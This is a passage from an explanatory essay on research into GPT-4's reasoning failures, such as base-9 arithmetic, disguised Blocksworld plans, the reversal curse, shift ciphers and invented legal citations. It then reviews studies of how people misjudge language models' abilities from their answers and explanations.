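To check whether GPT-4 had simply misunderstood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it for the number that follows a given number in each base. In base 9 it was right 90% of the time, so it had not simply misunderstood. The difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain the results either, since base 8 is no easier than base 9 in any obvious way. GPT-4 did better in the bases that are more common in writing. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

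GPT-4's accuracy also fell when other familiar tasks were altered. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time about whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, it scored 53.6%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, although it could correctly state where the swapped pieces stood. Accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, on logic problems rewritten to contradict common sense.

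Wu and colleagues accept that people may also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short, but expect them to manage if they have time to think and revise. They did not test any people, so the comparison remains a guess. GPT-4 was above chance on most of the altered tasks, and sixteen worked examples raised its score on base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. In the terms used earlier, it had some capability to add in base 9, but its reliability depended heavily on help that it did not need in base 10.

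Two-digit addition in base 9 is much easier than the research mathematics that leading models do in late 2026, but unusual versions of harder tasks may still cause them trouble.

### Planning with blocks

Blocksworld is an old test problem for planning software. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the planner must list the moves that produce a given stack, picking up only blocks with nothing on top of them. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 such problems with three to five blocks, described in ordinary English, and used a program to check each plan. GPT-4 solved 210 of them without a worked example. Adding an example did not help (206), and neither did adding one with the state of the blocks written out at each step (214). GPT-3.5 solved eight without an example. Of 50 people who each tried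 one problem after seeing an example, 39 produced a valid plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues then changed only the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the descriptions of the blocks changed in the same way. The prompt still defined what every action required and what it did, so the problems were identical for conventional planning software. GPT-4 solved one of the 600, and none when the names were random strings of letters and digits.

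This is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on what it had read about picking up and stacking things, not only on the rules in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 differs from people, because the 50 participants saw the problem with its usual names. Many of them might also have struggled with the changed names, for example to work out when the rules allowed them to "feast".

GPT-4 did much better with feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it another try at 50 problems it had failed, using the checking program to point out the errors in each plan for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, after 3.7 rounds on average. Unlike the retries on the MIT coursework, this method does not need an answer key, since a program can check a plan without having a solution to compare it with. With the disguised names, though, GPT-4 corrected only five plans out of 50.

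OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which reasoned at length before answering, were a clear improvement. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) found that they succeeded more often than GPT-4 on some of six planning tasks and found more efficient plans, but still broke rules and misread goals. By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks require much longer chains of dependent steps than rearranging five blocks.

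### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often could not make this inference. They invented 30 facts for each direction, wrote each fact in 30 ways, and trained GPT-3 on the sentences. One invented fact was that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called "Abyssal Melodies". The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. In that case, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set.

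A version with real people suggests that GPT-4 had the same weakness. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they asked ten times and counted a single right answer as success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify her son when given her name.

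The experiment with invented facts is the more reliable of the two, because the researchers controlled the relevant training text. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the members of each family in each order, and OpenAI may have trained it to be cautious about private individuals. But models from Meta's Llama family without such training showed the same asymmetry, so that training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

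GPT-4 can easily conclude that B is A when the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, so the weakness is in what training stores rather than in logic. The form of training also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned to predict the next token, with GLM, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

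So a remedy has existed since 2024, but these experiments do not show whether the leading models of late 2026 use it. Either way, users are now less likely to notice the problem, because a chatbot that searches the web can bring the fact into its context window, where the order does not matter.

### Why probable text was easier

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single explanation for such failures. It argues that because pre-training rewards a model for autoregression, or predicting each word of ordinary text from the words before it, the model should do better when a task involves ordinary text, even if that ought to make no difference. The paper predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is in writing, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is.

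Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding a message means moving every letter back by the same number of places, and this method works for any shift and any message. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and textbooks often use 1 as the simplest example. The other 22 shifts are rare.

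McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift of a shift cipher, telling it the shift and showing it an example. It decoded 82% correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and about half at a shift of 13. At every other shift it decoded less than 3%, including 2% at a shift of 2. A person who had learned the method from shifts of 1 and 3 would also be able to decode a shift of 2.

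They then kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of sentences made of shuffled, unlikely words. Its mistakes tended to turn strange text into normal text. When the hidden sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own".

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an answer given the evidence to the probability of the evidence given the answer:

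P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For someone who has mastered the cipher, "bjy" can only mean "owl", because "own" would be "bja". The probability of "bjy" given "own" is zero, so it does not matter how common "own" is. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and treats "bjy" as only 20 times more likely if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" after "a bridge of their", the odds favour "own" by 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1. The less a model has learned about a task, the more its answer depends on what people usually write. At a shift of 10, where GPT-4 could hardly decode anything, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

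Similar contrasts appeared in other tasks:

| Task | More common version | Less common version |
|---|---|---|
| Join letters from a list of words | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Multiply and add | 9/5 of a number, plus 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 of a number, plus 31: 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetically: 80% | in reverse: 32% |
| Put reversed words back in order | ordinary sentence: 97% | jumbled sentence: 53% |
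| Encode text with a shift of 13 | ordinary sentence: 21% | jumbled sentence: 11% |

Alphabetical order comes up on web pages about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, scoring 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards was not difficult in itself.

This account leaves some questions unresolved. McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how common each task was from public collections of web text, since OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. In those collections, a shift of 13 is by far the most common in shift ciphers, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They also asked for answers directly, without prompts designed to improve accuracy. That is reasonable because they claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a model, not that it is incapable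 of them.

For the same reason, the account does not apply to tasks that a model always gets right. As of late 2026, leading models make almost no errors on many simple tasks, so any remaining effect should be easiest to find in difficult ones.

### Committing to an answer before working it out

In his blog post *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (Second Thoughts, 2023), a programmer describes asking GPT-4 in April 2023 to pick three numbers that would form a prime number when written side by side. GPT-4 chose 2, 3 and 7 and said that 237 was prime. But 237 is 3 × 79. Adding the digits is enough to show that it isn't prime, because they sum to 12, which is divisible by 3, so 237 is too.

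Solving the problem requires testing candidates before announcing one. Someone who tried 237 and found the factor 3 could move on to 239, which is prime. GPT-4 announced its digits first. Once it had produced "2, 3, and 7", it could not replace those tokens and had to continue from them. Of the 360 three-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 143 are prime, so choosing digits this way without testing the number succeeds about 40% of the time at best. Because the request had mentioned a prime, the most natural continuation was to say that the number was prime and then give a reason.

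GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. When the programmer asked whether the answer was correct, it replied that 237 was 3 × 79 and apologised. It then chose 2, 3 and 1 and called 231 prime, although 231 is 3 × 77. The early commitment explains why it could not use the check the first time, but not why it again chose before checking. Another reason, the post suggests, is that the models had read few examples of people planning and revising, because most published writing presents finished thoughts without the false starts that led to them.

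Another of the programmer's questions shows how much writing out the steps could help. He asked GPT-4 to add the number of letters in "Afghanistan", the number of zodiac signs and the number of astronauts who have walked on the Moon. It wrote down 11, 12 and 12 and added them correctly to get 35. When he told it to give a single number with no working, its answer was 55, and on further tries 43 and 63. These are one person's examples, and he needed up to three wordings to find a good question, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it caused errors.

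A model of late 2026 that reasons before it replies still produces one token at a time, but it can test 237 in its hidden reasoning, reject it and try 239, so a wrong guess no longer has to become the answer.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

These studies suggest four causes: GPT-4 reproduced near matches from its training text, it favoured probable outputs, it read tokens instead of letters and digits, and it had no room for intermediate work. Each would produce a different pattern of failures, so the results can help to tell them apart.

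Tokens were probably not the main problem, because they can't explain why GPT-4 decoded a shift cipher with a shift of 3 but not one with a shift of 2, or why it could name a celebrity's mother but not the mother's child. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that it received as single tokens, and it spelled 99.9% correctly, so it had the information it needed about their letters. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on up to 90 million multiplication problems with one token per digit, and it still failed to multiply two three-digit numbers. GPT2-XL is much smaller than GPT-4, though, so tokens may still have caused some of GPT-4's errors.

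Lack of room for intermediate work made many tasks harder, but GPT-4 also had to produce the right steps. If room had been the only problem, GPT-4 would have recovered on multi-step tasks once it could write the steps down. The sum of 35 fits this explanation very well. But asking for steps raised accuracy in base 9 only from 23.4% to 38.6%, and lowered it in base 8 by 22 points. In Blocksworld, writing out the steps made almost no difference.

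If the models relied on near matches, their performance should depend on how closely a task resembles familiar examples, even when the logic stays the same. The block problems with disguised names support this, and so does a puzzle in the Second Thoughts post. In the classic version, a traveller must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. The programmer changed the rules so that the cabbage, rather than the goat, could not be left with either of the others. GPT-4 kept taking the goat first, as in the classic solution, even after many hints. It solved the puzzle when he replaced the three names with made-up words, although disguising the names in Blocksworld had sharply reduced its performance. Both results make sense if familiar names led the model to recall a pattern that helped with the blocks but was wrong for the altered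 river crossing.

The effects of near matches and probable outputs are harder to separate, because common tasks usually have common answers, but the cipher experiments do separate them. GPT-4 decoded the same 100 sentences far better at a shift of 3 than at a shift of 2. The correct outputs were identical, so their probability cannot explain the difference. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences far better than jumbled ones, which familiarity with the task cannot explain because the task was the same. Because the experiments show both effects, McCoy and colleagues include both in their account.

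The reversal curse is a problem for any explanation based on probable outputs alone. GPT-4 was better at naming Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, than at naming her son, although "Tom Cruise" is a far more common piece of text and should have been the easier answer. The difference probably came from the order in which the training text linked the names. Articles about a celebrity often go on to mention a parent, but few start from the parent.

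### Invented sources

The best-known failure of 2023 came from ordinary use, whereas the failures described so far came from tests that researchers had designed to cause errors. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, according to the Southern District of New York's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). His lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* puts the number of nonexistent opinions at six, all falsely attributed to named judges.

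Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a law firm's account, explains that one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research without understanding that it could invent cases. He admitted this on 25 May 2023, about a month and a half after the court first learned of the problem, and the lawyers had stood by the cases in the meantime. On 22 June Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them for defending the invented cases, and said he would not have done so if they had admitted the mistake at once.

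Researchers call a fluent but false or made-up statement by a model a hallucination. The output-probability account suggests why models are prone to hallucinating legal citations, although McCoy and colleagues did not test these. Citations have a regular form, with two parties, a court, a volume number and a year. A model trained on thousands of citations can produce that form even if it has learned nothing about a relevant case, much as GPT-4 produced a famous quotation when it could not decode a message. The invented citation looks real, so a reader has to look up the case to discover that it does not exist.

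Hallucination remains a weakness in late 2026, and leading models differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

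These rates are shares of the questions a model cannot answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model with a rate of 59% cannot answer 40 questions out of 100, it will give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer about 16 times. A model with a rate of 4% that could not answer the same 40 questions would give one or two wrong answers. Both models would answer the same number of questions correctly, but an unfamiliar case name from the first would be much more likely to be invented.

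## How do people judge a model's abilities from its answers?

The lawyer who used ChatGPT for research in the Avianca case did not know that it could invent court decisions, and he could not tell this from the style of its replies. Most users in 2023 were in a similar position. They could not inspect the training data or run a benchmark, so they judged what else the model could do from its replies to a few questions.

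Judging people's ability from a few answers usually works. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the small number of ways in which people misunderstand a concept. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples expose the mistake. Someone who defines a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one. Exams cover only a tiny part of a subject, so examiners depend on this regularity to infer how well someone knows the rest.

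The same inference is safe for a model only if its misunderstandings are as regular as a person's. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and more than a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example of the concept. Guessing would be wrong half the time on the second task. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, then wrote lines that did not rhyme. The contrast with people assumes that a person who defines a concept correctly understands it. That is safe enough for rhymes, but a student of game theory can memorise a definition without being able to apply it.

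### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) tested whether people expect a model to find the same questions hard as people do. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem, and it did worse than people on the problems that people found easy.

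Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for people. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by 0.32 points, about half the 0.65 points by which they lowered it for a randomly chosen person. Participants then saw how ChatGPT did on another problem. A failure lowered their confidence in ChatGPT more if that problem was easy for people, and a success raised it more if the problem was hard.

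These rules are sensible for judging a person, since someone who cannot add fractions is unlikely to be good at calculus. Applied to GPT-4, they lead people to disagree. Someone who first heard of it through its bar exam result had reason to raise their opinion of its general ability sharply, because it had succeeded at something very hard, while someone who watched it call 237 a prime number had reason to lower theirs sharply, because it had failed at something easy.

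More experience did not always correct the mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people two sets of problems. People did better than the AI on one set (78% against 66%) and much worse on the other (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI and saw the result of each. When the AI had a name and a human-like typing effect, 34% of participants still ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

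How humanlike an error was also mattered outside mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some of the mistakes were ones a person could make, as when a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one. Others were stranger, like answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more humanlike mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, and most of Dewey's answers were useful.

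Errors on easy tasks do not always reduce people's reliance on a model more than errors on hard tasks, however. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. More errors reduced the average bid from $0.27 to $0.21. But people bid almost as much after errors on simple diagrams ($0.23) as after errors on complex ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern of errors was easy to learn, whereas chatbot users rarely see a model's failures in such a clear order.

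People also started with high expectations of AI in general. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well they and a partner had done (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Those who never saw the real scores expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and a human partner only 0.8 more, although the AI and human partners had similar scores. Participants who saw the real scores after each set adjusted quickly, but after 16 sets they still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than human partners who did equally well. The AI partners were older language models, so these expectations came from people's general idea of AI and not from experience with ChatGPT.

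Kelly and colleagues' participants also expected an AI's ability to vary less across subjects than a person's. This belief was probably more harmful to GPT-4 users than general optimism, because the model's performance could change completely between two versions of the same task.

Knowing more about the technology may not remove these habits. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that people, including AI experts, interpret an opaque technology through what they know best, their own experience. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted a model's choices instead of its test answers. Their predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were closer to what people chose on average than to what GPT-4o chose.

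Human ability is not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning question could make both people and models more or less accurate. So even a person's answer to one question is an imperfect guide to their next, and people and models differ in degree in this respect.

### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) formalizes this kind of inference as the human generalization function, the rule that leads from a model's observed answer to a person's new belief about the model. That belief is written b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. People use these beliefs to decide what to use a model for, so its performance in use depends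 on which questions they trust it with.

A stronger model can therefore perform worse in practice. In Vafa and colleagues' example, the weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. After trying the weaker model, a user correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives the weaker model three arithmetic questions and the stronger model one question of each kind, the weaker model gets all three right and the stronger model gets two.

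Whether the stronger model is the worse choice depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose the user has one question of each kind. The weaker model answers one correctly, and the user leaves the other two unanswered or does them by hand. The stronger model answers two correctly and one incorrectly, so it is still the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

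Vafa and colleagues account for the harm of wrong answers in their measure. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile when b > α(1 − b), or b > α/(1 + α), where b is the user's confidence that the model will answer correctly. The user needs to be more than 50% confident when α = 1, and more than 99% confident when α = 99, which might suit medical advice.

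To learn how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people online about questions from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection designed to be difficult for language models. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered another question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

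A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's beliefs about a model's abilities. People generalized between related subjects, such as chemistry and metabolism, but not from a television sitcom to arithmetic. One respondent wrote that they had revised their belief because the model "had a problem with an easy question", the same reasoning that Dreyfuss and Raux found.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For each answer, let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

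yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

averaged over pairs of questions and divided by the highest score possible. It rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a higher α gives more weight to the doubt.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
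| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a small and far weaker model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when errors have serious consequences. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 answered more of the first questions correctly, which raised people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

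The reversal is small, though. GPT-4 was ahead of Alpaca by 0.103 at the 50% threshold and behind by 0.013 at 99%, and it still had the best score at 90%. At 99% the right answers hardly count, so the score almost equals people's average doubt about a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would, on average, give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. With a sample of 500 pairs of questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

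GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold does not show much skill at generalizing either. If people gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, a model that was right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38, or about 0.57. GPT-4 could therefore have come first because it was right more often than the other models, even if nobody knew when to trust it.

The comparison also relied on simulated beliefs rather than those of people who had used GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues fitted BERT, a small language model from 2018, to the survey answers and used it to simulate how people would revise their beliefs after seeing each model's answers. The calculus example shows convincingly that misplaced trust can make a better model perform worse in use, but it is much less certain that this happened to GPT-4.

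A smaller experiment in the same paper compared predictions about models with predictions about people. Respondents saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. When they expected the next answer to be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. Respondents who were more confident predicted people's answers more accurately, but the connection was less clear for models. The results fit the idea that people's rules for generalizing work better for people than for models, but the experiment covered only two tasks and the human answers came from 15 people.

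### Forecasting GPT-4's answers

In Carlini's forecasting game of August 2023, players made predictions about GPT-4's answers to 28 questions. On 26 of them, players did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.69. The exceptions were questions about the capital of France (0.117) and integration by parts (0.561). One of the highest average losses was on a question about the best move in tic-tac-toe (2.216). The mean loss over all 28 questions was 1.40, about what a player would get by giving a 25% probability to what happened (−ln 0.25).

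The players may still have usually been right, because a few overconfident forecasts can dominate the average. If 80 of 100 players lose 0.3 on a question and the other 20 lose 6.9, the average loss is about 1.6, even though most players leaned the right way. According to one player's results page, the player was 99.9% confident on 13 questions and right on ten of them. The three misses added 6.908 each to the player's total loss and made up 60% of it. Without them, the player's average loss would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.55.

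Another player did poorly without this kind of overconfidence. They never gave the actual outcome less than about a 10% probability, but their average loss was 0.85, and they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The choice of questions probably made the scores worse. Carlini invited readers to submit questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses" in GPT-4. If he picked the original 28 the same way, people with reasonable expectations would score poorly on them, as they would on a quiz about common misconceptions. The players had also found a security researcher's website and chosen to play, so they probably knew more about language models than most of the public, and may have been more confident too.

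The game is therefore good evidence that interested people were much too sure of their predictions about GPT-4, but weak evidence that they would do worse on an ordinary mix of questions than if they had always answered 50%. The averages do not show whether players expected too much of GPT-4 or too little, since log loss penalises both in the same way.

### Why fluent answers are convincing

Players of Carlini's game had to predict an answer from the question alone. Someone who reads the answer has more evidence, including how well it is written. Fluent writing about a subject is a good sign that a person knows it, because people usually learn the vocabulary and the subject together. Someone who has never studied contract law would struggle to write a page that sounds like a lawyer's. A language model can write fluently whether or not it has learned the particular fact in question, so its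 wrong answers can be as well written as its right ones.

A sign is informative only if it appears more often when the thing it indicates is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people who know an answer can explain it fluently, and that 20% of those who don't know it can give an equally fluent explanation. If a person has an even chance of knowing the answer, a fluent explanation raises the probability that they know it to 82% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). Now suppose that a model writes fluently 99% of the time when it is right and 97% of the time when it is wrong. If it has an even chance of being right, a fluent answer raises that chance only to 50.5%, but a reader who judged the model as if it were a person would be 82% confident in the answer.

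*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In total, 301 people took part in experiments with GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. In the basic experiment with GPT-3.5, 41 people each read 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

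The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For example, suppose someone gives probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers and 85% and 50% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher probability in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so someone who is too confident about every answer can still have a high AUC.

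| Model and questions | AUC of people's confidence | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o (small version), short answers | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People were only slightly better than chance with all three models. For the multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence is the probability it gave to the answer it chose, which chatbot users do not normally see. This probability was a much better guide than the explanation, so the explanations left out useful information that it contained.

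Most participants could not check the answers from their own knowledge. When they replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it (0.600 versus 0.579). Real experts might do better, but people often ask chatbots about things they do not know.

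The questions were also harder than usual. Steyvers and colleagues chose 350 on which GPT-3.5's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and it got only 55% of them right, compared with the 70% that OpenAI reported for the whole of MMLU. Participants overestimated its accuracy, perhaps partly because of this selection, since anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The selection matters less for people's AUC, which isn't affected by general optimism, but it may have raised the AUC of the model's own confidence by including more questions on which the model was unsure.

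In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain their wording was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Across all three models, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version.

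The people who ranked ChatGPT's replies during its training had also favoured longer ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such preferences may have led models to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

People were less confident when an explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure. When the analysis included only cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. People could interpret expressions of doubt, but the default explanations contained too few of them.

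### Reasoning that readers can see

Later models can write long chains of reasoning, which might help readers judge an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. They showed high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answer. The other groups, each the same size, also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

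Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their results are more mixed. Seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 55%. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers more, to about 58%, while arguments on both sides lowered it to about 47%. People who saw either the full reasoning or both sides judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

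Each group had about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The safest reading is that people misjudged many answers even when they could see the model's reasoning. This agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' results for older models, although seeing the full reasoning may have helped a little.

People can also judge answers by signs other than fluency. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They took explanations as a reason to trust it and inconsistent replies as a reason to doubt it. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A user may therefore learn more by asking the same question again than by asking for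 a longer explanation.

### Do errors fall where people expect them?

Users could cope with a model's mistakes if the mistakes occurred only on hard questions or were easy to notice. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether either was true of 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models included GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. They added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and did practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each question came in 15 natural wordings.

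Zhou and colleagues measured how hard the questions seemed by asking people how likely others were to fail them. They matched these estimates to simple features, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and put all the tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, while a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

People's expectations were a useful guide on average, since the models were right less often on questions that people thought were harder. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found no connection between ChatGPT's success and how hard the problems were for humans, probably because their school mathematics problems covered a much narrower range of difficulty than Zhou and colleagues' sums, which had numbers of up to 100 digits.

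But Zhou and colleagues found hardly any level of difficulty at which users could stop checking the models' answers. The models still failed some very easy questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Users therefore can't safely trust a model with easy questions just because they have seen it handle hard ones.

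The form of the failures changed too. Early models often produced text that obviously did not answer the question. Zhou and colleagues call this avoidance, and include replies in which a model declines to answer. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, so nearly all its failures were wrong answers that looked plausible. The models generally did not avoid harder questions more often, although a careful person might.

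Zhou and colleagues use "less reliable" in the paper's title to mean that users had more difficulty predicting and noticing the newer models' errors. In the usual sense, the newer models were more reliable, since they gave more correct answers and their results depended less on the wording of the prompt.

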